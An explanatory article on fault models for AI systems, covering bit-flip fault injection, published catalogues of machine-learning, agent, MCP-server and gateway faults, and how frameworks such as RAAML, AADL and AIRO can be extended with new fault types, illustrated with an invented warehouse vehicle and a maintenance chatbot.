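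- *Propagation to failure:* the wrong number changes the answer from "person" to "no person", and the vehicle does not brake.

The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.50000006, which almost never matters. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10^38, which can swamp every other number in the calculation.

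For an invented warehouse shift, let the chance that a flipped bit is present be 0.02, the chance that the detector then reads it 0.5, and the chance that the resulting error leads to a failure 0.1. The probabilities multiply because each one assumes that the previous step has happened:

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001

The vehicle would therefore fail because of a flipped bit in about one shift in 1,000. Waiting for natural flips would take too long, since only one shift in 50 has one. With **fault injection**, an engineer flips bits on purpose and counts the activated faults and failures. If 1,000 injections lead to 500 activated faults and 50 failures, she estimates the last two factors at 0.5 and 0.1. Their product, 5%, has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 6.5%, so the chance of a failure per shift is between about 0.0007 and 0.0013 if the 0.02 is right.

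The engineer cannot check the 0.02 figure by injecting faults, because she put every fault there herself. It has to come from records of similar computers or from radiation experiments. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes neutron tests on Google's AI chips in which faults were frequent but most did not change the neural networks' answers.

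The other two factors depend on where the engineer injects the faults. One tool, PyTorchFI, changes values in a network's convolution layers, which detect local patterns in an image. If errors elsewhere do more harm, her figure of 0.1 is too low. A circuit stuck in one state needs a different fault model from a flipped bit, because the circuit can produce an error every time the program uses it.

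### Early catalogues

In 2019, Microsoft and Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center published a common vocabulary for failures in machine learning. It separates intentional failures, which an attacker causes, from unintentional ones.

That December, system-safety engineers discussed failure modes in machine learning on a mailing list. In *Failure Modes in ML*, Ladkin (2019) criticised the field's vocabulary in general rather than particular entries on a list. He objected that people in "AI safety" do not use "safety" in the IEC's sense of freedom from unacceptable risk, and that they sometimes confuse safety with reliability. The two differ in the warehouse example, where a vehicle whose detector reliably finds people is still unsafe if it is moving too fast to stop. Ladkin also disliked the IEC's definition, and suggested defining safety through the analysis and avoidance of harm.

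He argued that nobody can measure the probability of a cyberattack, so its risk cannot be a combination of probability and severity. If he is right, an intentional failure has no equivalent of the 0.02 in the bit-flip calculation. He proposed dividing an attack into five stages and estimating, for each stage it may have reached, the chance that it is already at the next. This keeps the conditional steps of the calculation without requiring a single probability for the whole attack.

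Another engineer in the discussion, Bruce Hunter, suggested that machine-learning failures resemble systematic failures because they follow deterministically from the learning process, the environment and the data. Ladkin doubted this because the calculations involve trillions of numbers, and he did not think anyone could determine the effect of their rounding errors. Even if Hunter is right in principle, engineers who cannot trace those effects can locate a learned fault only roughly. Hunter also noted that a system that keeps learning in use can acquire new faults after validation.

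Humbatova and colleagues (2020) looked for faults that developers had encountered in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They examined 1,059 commits (records of code changes) and issues (reported problems) from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Yu and colleagues. They also interviewed practitioners. Typical faults include giving a model a table of numbers with its rows and columns swapped, or selecting the wrong processor for a calculation.

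A catalogue like this can show whether testing tools reproduce real faults. In **mutation testing**, engineers alter the training data or the training program, then compare the new model with the original. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) note in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* that the mutation tools Humbatova's team checked covered only a fraction of the real faults. A later tool, DeepCrime, offers 24 kinds of alteration, including removing training data and changing labels.

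The warehouse engineers could test their suspected fault the same way, by removing the few pictures of crouching people, retraining the detector and counting the misses. If the number hardly changed, they would have a reason to look for a different fault, although those pictures may have been too few to help even before they were removed.

### Faults, symptoms and causes in AI agents

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) studies the software behind AI agents and gives separate lists of faults, the symptoms that developers notice, and root causes.

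They collected closed issues and accepted code changes from 40 popular Python projects on GitHub, then used GPT-4.1 to remove entries that were not about bugs. This left 13,602 entries. When they checked 68 of the model's decisions, they agreed with about 85%, so the collection probably still contained some entries that were not about bugs. Two of the researchers then analysed a sample of 385 entries by hand, with the same proportions of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications as the full collection.

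One study of faults in AI agents identified 34 types in four groups. The largest group, with 155 faults, covers problems in the infrastructure around the agent, such as incompatible library versions. Another 86 faults concern reasoning and control, 67 context and memory, and 62 the use of tools. Even the reasoning and control group covers software problems, such as wrong model settings and loops that never stop, rather than gaps in what a model has learned.

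An installation problem in the crewAI framework shows how the lists relate. The fault was a dependency on a library that does not support Windows, and the symptom was a failed installation. The root cause was what Shah and colleagues call dependency drift, in which outside software no longer matches a project's assumptions.

Mismatched data formats were the most common root cause, with 101 cases, followed by dependency drift with 79. The three lists total 370 faults, 352 symptoms and 361 root causes instead of 385, so some cases apparently lack a label on at least one list.

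Shah and colleagues then looked for labels that often occur together, using a method called association rule mining. They measured the strength of each rule by its *confidence*:

confidence (X → Y) = cases with both X and Y / cases with X

Dependency drift was the root cause of 26 of the 28 failed installations (a confidence of 93%), but it accounts for only 22% of root causes overall. A developer who sees a failed installation therefore has good reason to check the library versions first.

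A rule that predicts a symptom from a type of fault can be much weaker in the opposite direction. About 61% of faults in structured data (28 of 46) appeared as data and validation errors. But a developer looking for a fault starts from the symptom. Only 35% of data and validation errors (28 of 80) came from faults in structured data, so she would be wrong about two times in three if she assumed that source.

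Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the rules show which labels occur together, not what caused what. Some rules may also reflect how the researchers worded the labels, since the same people assigned all three to each case. For example, similar wording may explain why "exception handling failure" often occurs with "unhandled exceptions".

Of 145 developers surveyed, 122 (about 84%) said that the taxonomy covered the faults they had met. The developers rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average. This rating measures whether the fault types seemed relevant, which is not quite the same as whether developers had experienced them. Developers with less than six months of work on agents gave the highest average rating, 4.13, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

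Some developers also named gaps, including answers that look correct but are logically wrong, agents that misread one another's messages, and tasks that get stuck waiting for a person's approval.

The researchers' data probably leave out some faults. They treated problems that nobody could reproduce as noise, which would exclude many elusive faults. The sample could also lack wrong answers that went unreported because they looked plausible.

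### Protocol servers and gateways

Many agents use other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. An MCP server makes the tools available. Owotogbe and colleagues started with 473 actively maintained server projects, identified 833 discussions of confirmed faults, and sorted these into 11 categories and 27 subcategories. In the final round, two researchers classified the discussions independently, and their agreement gave a kappa of 0.94.

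One of their entries comes close to a complete fault model. Some servers send messages through standard output, the channel on which programs normally print text. The fault is an instruction that prints something else to that channel. It becomes active when the server runs the instruction, the error is stray text among the messages, and the failure occurs when the client cannot read the messages. A tester can inject this fault by making the server print one extra line.

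Tools accounted for 192 of the 833 faults, more than any other category. Some servers reported success even though they had done the wrong thing, so a monitor that counted only error messages would have missed the problem. The study counts a defect only after it has disrupted the server in operation, which leaves out dormant faults.

Owotogbe and colleagues invited about 1,200 developers to check the taxonomy, and 55 replied. According to the abstract, respondents had encountered an average of 20 of the 27 subcategories. But in the detailed results, an average of 44% of respondents had encountered each subcategory, or about 12 of 27 per respondent. The questionnaire had 45 items, which the researchers later merged into 27. Because 44% of 45 is about 20, the abstract may combine the average for the original 45 items with the later total of 27. Still, at least a quarter of respondents had encountered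 any given subcategory.

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) covers gateways, which pass an application's requests to several AI providers. It classifies failures by where they begin and whether ordinary monitoring would notice them. A *loud* failure produces a signal such as a crash or an error code, while a *silent* failure returns the code for success but delivers the wrong content. Avižienis and colleagues draw a similar distinction between signalled and unsignalled failures. The two criteria in *Failure Atlas* form a grid of ten cells, and its five entries fill four of them.

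| Where the failure begins | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One waiting call blocks the other requests | No entry |
| Streaming of answers | No entry | The gateway mixes up parts of separate tool requests |
| Conversation state | No entry | One request erases a turn that another has added |
| Model behaviour | No entry | No entry |
| Costs and limits | Many clients retry at the same moment; a usage counter never goes down again | No entry |

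The lost turn is an example of a silent failure. Two processes read the same conversation history, and each adds a turn and saves its own version. The later save erases the other process's turn, so the model answers the next question from an incomplete history. Pandey and Singh noticed this only because they were also measuring how consistently the model kept to its assigned persona.

The conclusion that the most severe failures are silent is based on only two silent examples. One loud failure was also severe, because simultaneous retries made 25% of requests fail permanently. Whether a failure is loud also depends on the monitoring. If the gateway checked for missing turns, the same fault would produce a loud failure.

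The empty row for model behaviour is the most important gap for machine learning. Pandey and Singh include it because people often report problems such as invented facts, but they found no case with evidence as good as that for the other entries. The case of the warehouse detector missing a worker would belong in the silent cell of that row.

### What the catalogues really list

The names of these catalogues don't reliably indicate what they contain. The table compares each catalogue's label for its entries with what those entries are in dependability terms.

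| Catalogue | Its name for the entries | What they mostly are | An entry that shows this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Harvard | Failure modes | A mixture of attacks, causes and failures | Data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data |
| Humbatova and colleagues | Faults | Faults | Input with its rows and columns swapped |
| Shah and colleagues | Faults, symptoms and root causes | All three, with some overlap | Concurrency problems, which appear on every list |
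| Owotogbe and colleagues | Runtime faults, but "failure modes" in a caption | Faults, many named after the wrong output | A message without its identifier |
| Pandey and Singh | Failure modes | Faults, with an account of how they lead to failures | A usage counter that never goes down |
| Yu and colleagues | Failures | Mostly faults | Defective code |

A name that describes the incorrect output can still be useful, because one component's failure can be a fault for the next. Someone testing an MCP client can inject a message that lacks an identifier without needing to know why a server might send one. But a developer repairing the server has to find the code that omitted the identifier, and she can't locate it from the entry's name.

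### Which faults can engineers inject?

Yu and colleagues reviewed 160 papers and code repositories to compare the faults that researchers had observed with those that existing tools could inject. They divided AI systems into six layers and compared 57 types of fault across them. Together, the tools could inject 36 of these types, or 63%.

| Layer | Types that some tool can inject | A type that no listed tool can inject |
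|---|---|---|
| Service that users contact | 7 of 9 | Defective code |
| Model and its training | 10 of 10 | None |
| Framework for building models | 2 of 6 | Incorrect use of the framework's functions |
| Toolkit for programming the chips | 6 of 11 | A broken link between graphics chips |
| Platform that schedules the work | 5 of 11 | Competition for graphics chips |
| Hardware and network | 6 of 10 | Running out of memory |

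These figures weight every type equally, although some are much more common than others. In an analysis of deep-learning jobs by Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang group that studied failure attribution), graphics chips running out of memory accounted for 65% of the failures specific to deep learning. None of the hardware tools in the comparison could inject that condition. The survey dates from 2024, so newer tools may have closed some of the gaps.

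The perfect score for models is also less reassuring than it looks, because Yu and colleagues count a fault type as covered if a tool can inject some version of it. A tool that removes training images at random would count as covering poor data, but it would not reproduce the warehouse's fault, where the training data had almost no images of one posture. At the framework level, they count algorithm faults as covered by tools that mainly flip bits or change stored values, although a programmer's incorrect formula could produce a very different pattern of errors.

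Most tools also inject a single fault into a single layer, although real faults can spread. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how faults spread in data centres that train AI models. Its graph covers the hardware, the hardware's built-in software, the programs that diagnose problems, and the programs that schedule repairs. As in the bit-flip calculation, each arrow shows the probability that a fault at one point leads to a fault at the next. It also shows how long this takes.

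One platform produced 72,550 repair tickets in four years, and 49% involved faults that crossed between layers. Tickets that involved all four layers took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for those confined to one. The platform's 233 planned tests exercised only 20.6% of the arrows in its graph, and a newer platform's 384 tests exercised only 25% of the arrows in its own graph.

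Kulkarni and colleagues propose choosing each new injection based on which arrows remain untested. Their method covered every arrow on three platforms within 9 to 12 rounds. But for the platform with the repair tickets, this result came from a simulation based on past incidents, and the physical check on the newest platform tested only four arrows. Even complete coverage includes only the arrows engineers have drawn. Kulkarni and colleagues derived their fault types from past incidents, so a kind of fault nobody has seen may have no arrow to test.

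## How can a fault model take in new kinds of fault?

When a new kind of fault appears, engineers have to add it to their fault model before they can test for it systematically, and a careless addition can spoil the records they already have. A fault model is extensible if it passes four tests:

1. *Addition:* engineers can add a fault type without redefining the existing ones.
2. *Old records:* records from before the addition stay correct.
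3. *One place:* each fault belongs under only one entry.
4. *Links:* an entry for a component can point to an entry for the whole system.

An ordinary spreadsheet passes the first test because anyone can add a row, but it helps little with the other three. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reports that FMEA documents often use inconsistent terms and are hard to reuse or connect to models of the system.

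### Adding a special case

Fault models usually pass the first test through *inheritance*, in which a new entry is a special case of a general one and takes on its properties. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that sets computing standards, uses inheritance in its Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML). RAAML extends SysML, a language for drawing models of a system's parts and their connections. According to the documentation of the modelling tool Gaphor, RAAML's general library includes classes for causes, failure modes, effects, hazards, activation and error propagation. Separate libraries adapt these classes to FMEA, fault trees, STPA and other methods.

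OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) Libraries and Profiles* (2021) lets users add their own concepts and redefine properties such as severity for a single method. A company could therefore add "outdated document" as a kind of cause without changing the definition of "cause".

RAAML itself has grown in this way. Version 1.0 appeared in April 2023 and version 1.1 in December 2025. *OMG Standard to Extend SysML to Reliability Engineering* (Hecht, Juknevičius and colleagues, 2024) describes a library that version 1.1 added for reliability block diagrams, which show how a system's reliability depends on its parts. A test version of 1.2, described in OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language* (2026), also covers functional hazard assessment.

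AADL, a language for describing how a system's software and hardware fit together, has a library of error types that users can extend. In *The AADL Error Library*, Procter and Feiler (2018) give the example of an "item value error", a wrong value in a single message. Its two subtypes separate errors the system itself can detect from those it can't. A detectable error can be a value that is out of range, such as a percentage above 100, or one that is impossible to represent, such as text where the program expects a number. In a military avionics project, analysts extended the general type for a missing service to represent the failure of a specific subsystem.

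Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, began with a single *ontology* of AI risk, a machine-readable set of concepts and the relations between them. It became harder to manage and reuse as they added to it, so they separated the general concepts from the special cases. The general concepts went into AIRO, a core of 56 classes such as "AI system" and "risk source", and the special cases into VAIR, a vocabulary of 402 more specific classes. New drafts of the AI Act kept adding special cases but hardly changed the core.

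### Keeping old records correct

Golpayegani and colleagues tracked seven versions of the AI Act between 2021 and 2024. When lawmakers removed some purposes from the list of high-risk uses, the researchers kept those purposes in VAIR. A company's old description of its system therefore still refers to an existing concept, but the company has to check whether the law still treats that purpose as high-risk.

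The ontologies did not have a separate release for each draft of the law, so someone who described a system in 2023 would have to search the change history to find which definitions applied then. A version number in every record would avoid this search. Version numbers will matter again if the final text of prEN 18228 changes the European definitions of hazard and harm.

A useful addition to a fault model can disturb old records, as an extension of the AIAG and VDA handbook's list of failures shows. The handbook lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) adapts the list to vehicles with AI components and adds an eighth type, *early function*.

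Their case study is a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs. An AI module uses camera footage of the road to report the new limit and the distance to the sign. The distance is continuous, so it can be too large. The speed limit is categorical because it comes from a fixed set of values, so the researchers classify a wrong limit as "partial function" rather than "degraded" or "exceeding". The module can report the correct limit with an excessive distance, so they analyse the two outputs separately and then combine the results.

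The categories worked in this case, but Campean and colleagues call the validation preliminary. They analysed a feature at the concept stage, before anything that could fail had been built. An added category can also clash with an existing label. In their paper, "EF" stands for exceeding function in one list but seems to mean early function in a later table.

Before the list had a category for early outputs, a team would have recorded a correct speed limit that arrived too early as "unintended function". Suppose a carmaker recorded 12 unintended functions last year, of which five were early outputs. If the same failures occur this year, the carmaker will record seven unintended functions and five early outputs under the new list. Unintended functions will seem to have fallen by 42%, although the cars have not improved.

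Making "early function" a subtype of "unintended function" would keep the old records for speed limits correct. It would not work for every output, because teams could previously record an early continuous output as either "unintended" or "intermittent". For those outputs, somebody has to reopen the old files or start a new series of counts.

### Giving each fault one place

In the AADL library, error types with the same parent exclude one another, so a value error cannot be both detectable and undetectable. But a message can have a wrong value and arrive late, because value errors and timing errors belong to separate families.

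The library classifies errors by their effects. Procter and Feiler give five reasons for this, including that classifying by cause can put the same fault in different classes in different systems, and that the number of possible causes is practically unlimited. Classified by effect, a temperature reading that is too high is a value error whether a sensor broke or a programmer used the wrong formula. However, a repair crew still needs a separate field for the cause.

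AIRO's classes can overlap. When a checking tool reported that the ontology lacked rules to keep some classes separate, Golpayegani and colleagues chose not to add them because one thing can belong to several classes. In their example of a tool that monitors students during exams, the same company is both the provider and the developer. Overlap makes sense for such roles, but if two risk sources overlap, an analyst could mistakenly count one event twice.

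Putting a list into a machine-readable format does not solve this problem either. One such version of Microsoft's failure modes has 11 intentional and six unintended entries, each with an identifier, a name and a description. Two identifiers begin with 10 and none with 11. Reprogramming a machine-learning system and fooling it with an altered physical object are different attacks, but their entries have the same description, so a newcomer could not tell from the descriptions which to choose. No field connects a failure mode to its causes or effects.

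### Linking components to the whole system

AADL users state which errors each component can produce, receive or pass on, and software then traces these errors through the model's connections. *Architecture Fault Modeling and Analysis with the Error Model Annex, Version 2*, a guide to this notation, explains that users can also specify which components should detect, report and manage a problem.

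In the military avionics project, information about the aircraft's position travelled along two paths, one of which took much longer to compute than the other. The analysts therefore found an "asymmetric timing error", meaning that copies of the same information differed in timing. A team that listed each component's faults separately could easily have missed this error, because it arose from the difference between the paths.

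RAAML's libraries for FMEA and fault trees specialise the same general classes, which makes it easier to connect a failure in one analysis to an event in another. The warehouse team could use such a link to show that a missed detection in the detector's FMEA leads to the collision at the top of the vehicle's fault tree.

### Adding an outdated document

In this invented example, technicians who maintain the warehouse vehicles ask a chatbot for instructions. The chatbot searches an index of manuals and writes an answer from the passages it finds. The old manual required a brake check every 12 months. The new edition requires one every 6 months, but nobody replaced the old edition in the index.

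| Field | New entry | What existing entries supply |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The chatbot's index of manuals | The index, if the system model already includes it |
| Fault | The index contains a manual that a newer edition has replaced | Only the general class "cause" |
| Activation | A technician asks about an instruction that has changed | RAAML's class "activation", but not the condition |
| Error | The retrieved passage gives 12 months instead of 6 | AADL's "item value error" |
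| Propagation | The language model copies the interval into its answer | A way to describe the path, in both RAAML and AADL |
| Failure mode | The chatbot gives the wrong interval | "Partial function", from Campean and colleagues |
| Effect | The technician checks the brakes too late, and the vehicle does not brake | "Does not brake", from the vehicle's FMEA |
| Linked hazard | A vehicle moving near people | The same hazard in the warehouse's records |

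The team has to write the fault, the activation condition and the path, but it can reuse existing entries for most of the rest. "Partial function" is an odd name for a completely wrong answer, but it applies here if manuals allow only fixed intervals, such as 3, 6 or 12 months, because the answer is then categorical.

Sun and colleagues' framework for component faults helps make the activation condition more precise. One of its patterns requires events to happen in a certain order. Here, the manufacturer must change the manual after the team has indexed it and before the technician asks. Another pattern requires the component to be in a particular state, so the team should also record whether the index contains both editions or only the old one.

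A precise activation condition makes testing much easier. Suppose the new edition changed 8 of the manual's 400 instructions, the index contains only the old edition, and technicians ask about every instruction equally often. Each question has a 2% chance of activating the fault, so a tester who asks 50 random questions would miss it about 36% of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). If she knows the activation condition, she can compare the two editions and ask about the 8 changed instructions.

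The word "outdated" might tempt somebody to record a timing error. The AADL library gives formal definitions that help to settle the matter. If v is the value a message delivers, V the set of correct values, δ the delivery time and D the permitted range of delivery times, then:

- a value error means v ∉ V;
- a late delivery means δ > D.

The passage is a value error because v is 12 months and V contains only 6 months. It arrives within a second, so it is not late.

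The team still has to choose a subtype. Twelve months is a plausible interval, so a range check would not reject it. The error is undetectable to the system if the chatbot has no information about editions, but becomes detectable if the team adds the date of each edition and a list of current manuals. The subtype therefore depends on the chatbot's design as well as on the document.

The new entry leaves the definition of "cause" unchanged and links the chatbot to the vehicle. Old records that say only "value error" remain correct, but someone would have to reopen them to find out which involved an outdated document. The new entry could also overlap with an existing one. If the list already contains "poor data quality", the team should make "outdated document" a subtype of it or explain how the two differ.

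### Problems that structure cannot prevent

Making it easy to add entries to a fault model also makes it easier to enter the same fault twice under different names. One team might add "outdated document", another "stale index" and a third "old manual". If ten incidents are split four, three and three between these names, "vague instructions", with five incidents, wrongly looks like the most common cause. Software can enforce a rule that no fault belongs to both of two classes, but it may not detect that two names mean the same thing.

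A review before each addition can catch such duplicates. Golpayegani and colleagues proposed their concepts to the community group that maintains the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a machine-readable vocabulary for data protection. The group had to agree on the concepts and their relevance before including them. Such a review takes time, so a company may want a temporary label for incidents it cannot yet classify.

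People may choose different entries for the same incident even when the list is clean, as the agreement scores for AI failures and harms show. An ontology can also add another definition of a term. AIRO, for example, defines risk as a state of uncertainty with the potential to cause harm, which differs from the definitions in the AI Act and ISO 31073. Golpayegani and colleagues state this difference, but a company that combines AIRO with older records would still have two meanings of "risk".

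The formal structure can itself contain mistakes. The issue tracker for OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language* lists 19 open issues. Some concern the classes "vulnerability" and "weakness", which the specification does not mark consistently with similar classes.

No one can prove that a list of fault types is complete. Procter and Feiler come closest by using logical divisions, since every value error must be either detectable or undetectable. Yet they accidentally left their library without a type for unexpected messages that arrive more often than a set limit, although they included the matching type for missing messages.

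A logical division also covers only the kinds of deviation that its creators considered. A message can be correct and on time but still reach someone who should not see it. Procter and Feiler acknowledge that leaks of privileged data have no equivalent among traditional safety errors and will probably require changes to the library.

### Testing whether a list covers enough

Researchers can look for gaps by trying to classify cases they did not use to build the list. If new cases need no new entries, the list has reached *saturation*. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Vidal, Ivaki and Laranjeiro, 2026) is a careful example from outside AI. Smart contracts are programs that carry out agreements on a blockchain, and users often cannot repair them after release.

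Vidal and colleagues began with 23 failure modes from the literature and revised their taxonomy over five rounds. They then tested it by carrying out a more systematic literature review, matching the effects of all 94 vulnerabilities in a catalogue to failure modes in the taxonomy, and classifying incidents reported after their original search. None of these tests produced a new failure mode.

The later incidents are especially useful because they could not have influenced the original list. But broad entries make saturation easier to reach. A list with an entry for "any other wrong result" would never need a new one, although an investigator would learn very little from that entry. So researchers should also check whether the cases under each entry have enough in common to guide a test or a repair.

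The number of new cases matters too. Suppose 5% of incidents are of a kind missing from the list. If researchers classify 60 randomly chosen incidents, there is about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046) that all of them fit the list. With 20 incidents, the chance is about 36%. Incident collections are rarely random samples, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Surveys of developers can reveal faults missing from published cases, although developers can report only faults they have noticed. Humbatova and colleagues checked their list of deep-learning faults through interviews and a follow-up survey, and developers in the study of agent faults named several problems that its taxonomy lacked.

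Coverage tests for AI risk ontologies are still limited. Golpayegani and colleagues tried AIRO and VAIR on an invented exam-monitoring tool, Uber's facial recognition check for drivers, and VioGén, a Spanish police system that assesses the danger of repeated domestic violence. They wanted to show that the ontologies could describe different kinds of system, and do not claim that they are comprehensive. For the two real systems, they looked for well-documented cases, so the test does not show how well the ontologies handle incomplete incident reports.

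### Who uses these models?

RAAML has some support from industry. *Model based risk analysis with RAAML in IBM Engineering Systems Design Rhapsody* (2021) presents it as a way to bring risk analysis into the tools that engineers already use for design. Airbus, Boeing, Ford and NASA are among the organisations that contributed to the 2026 test version, which suggests that they see a need for a shared language but does not show how many of their engineers use RAAML. There is more direct evidence for the AADL library, which analysts have used to study an industrial accident and an individual component as well as the military project.

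Golpayegani and colleagues examined works that cited their earlier papers on AIRO and VAIR, excluding the first author's own work. Of the 63 works that cited AIRO, 22 reused the ontology in some form, and 8 of the 58 that cited VAIR reused VAIR. Some imported the files, while others only borrowed concepts. IBM's research group reused AIRO in a tool for cataloguing AI risks, and Nokia Bell Labs adopted Golpayegani and colleagues' method for deciding whether the AI Act treats a system as high-risk.
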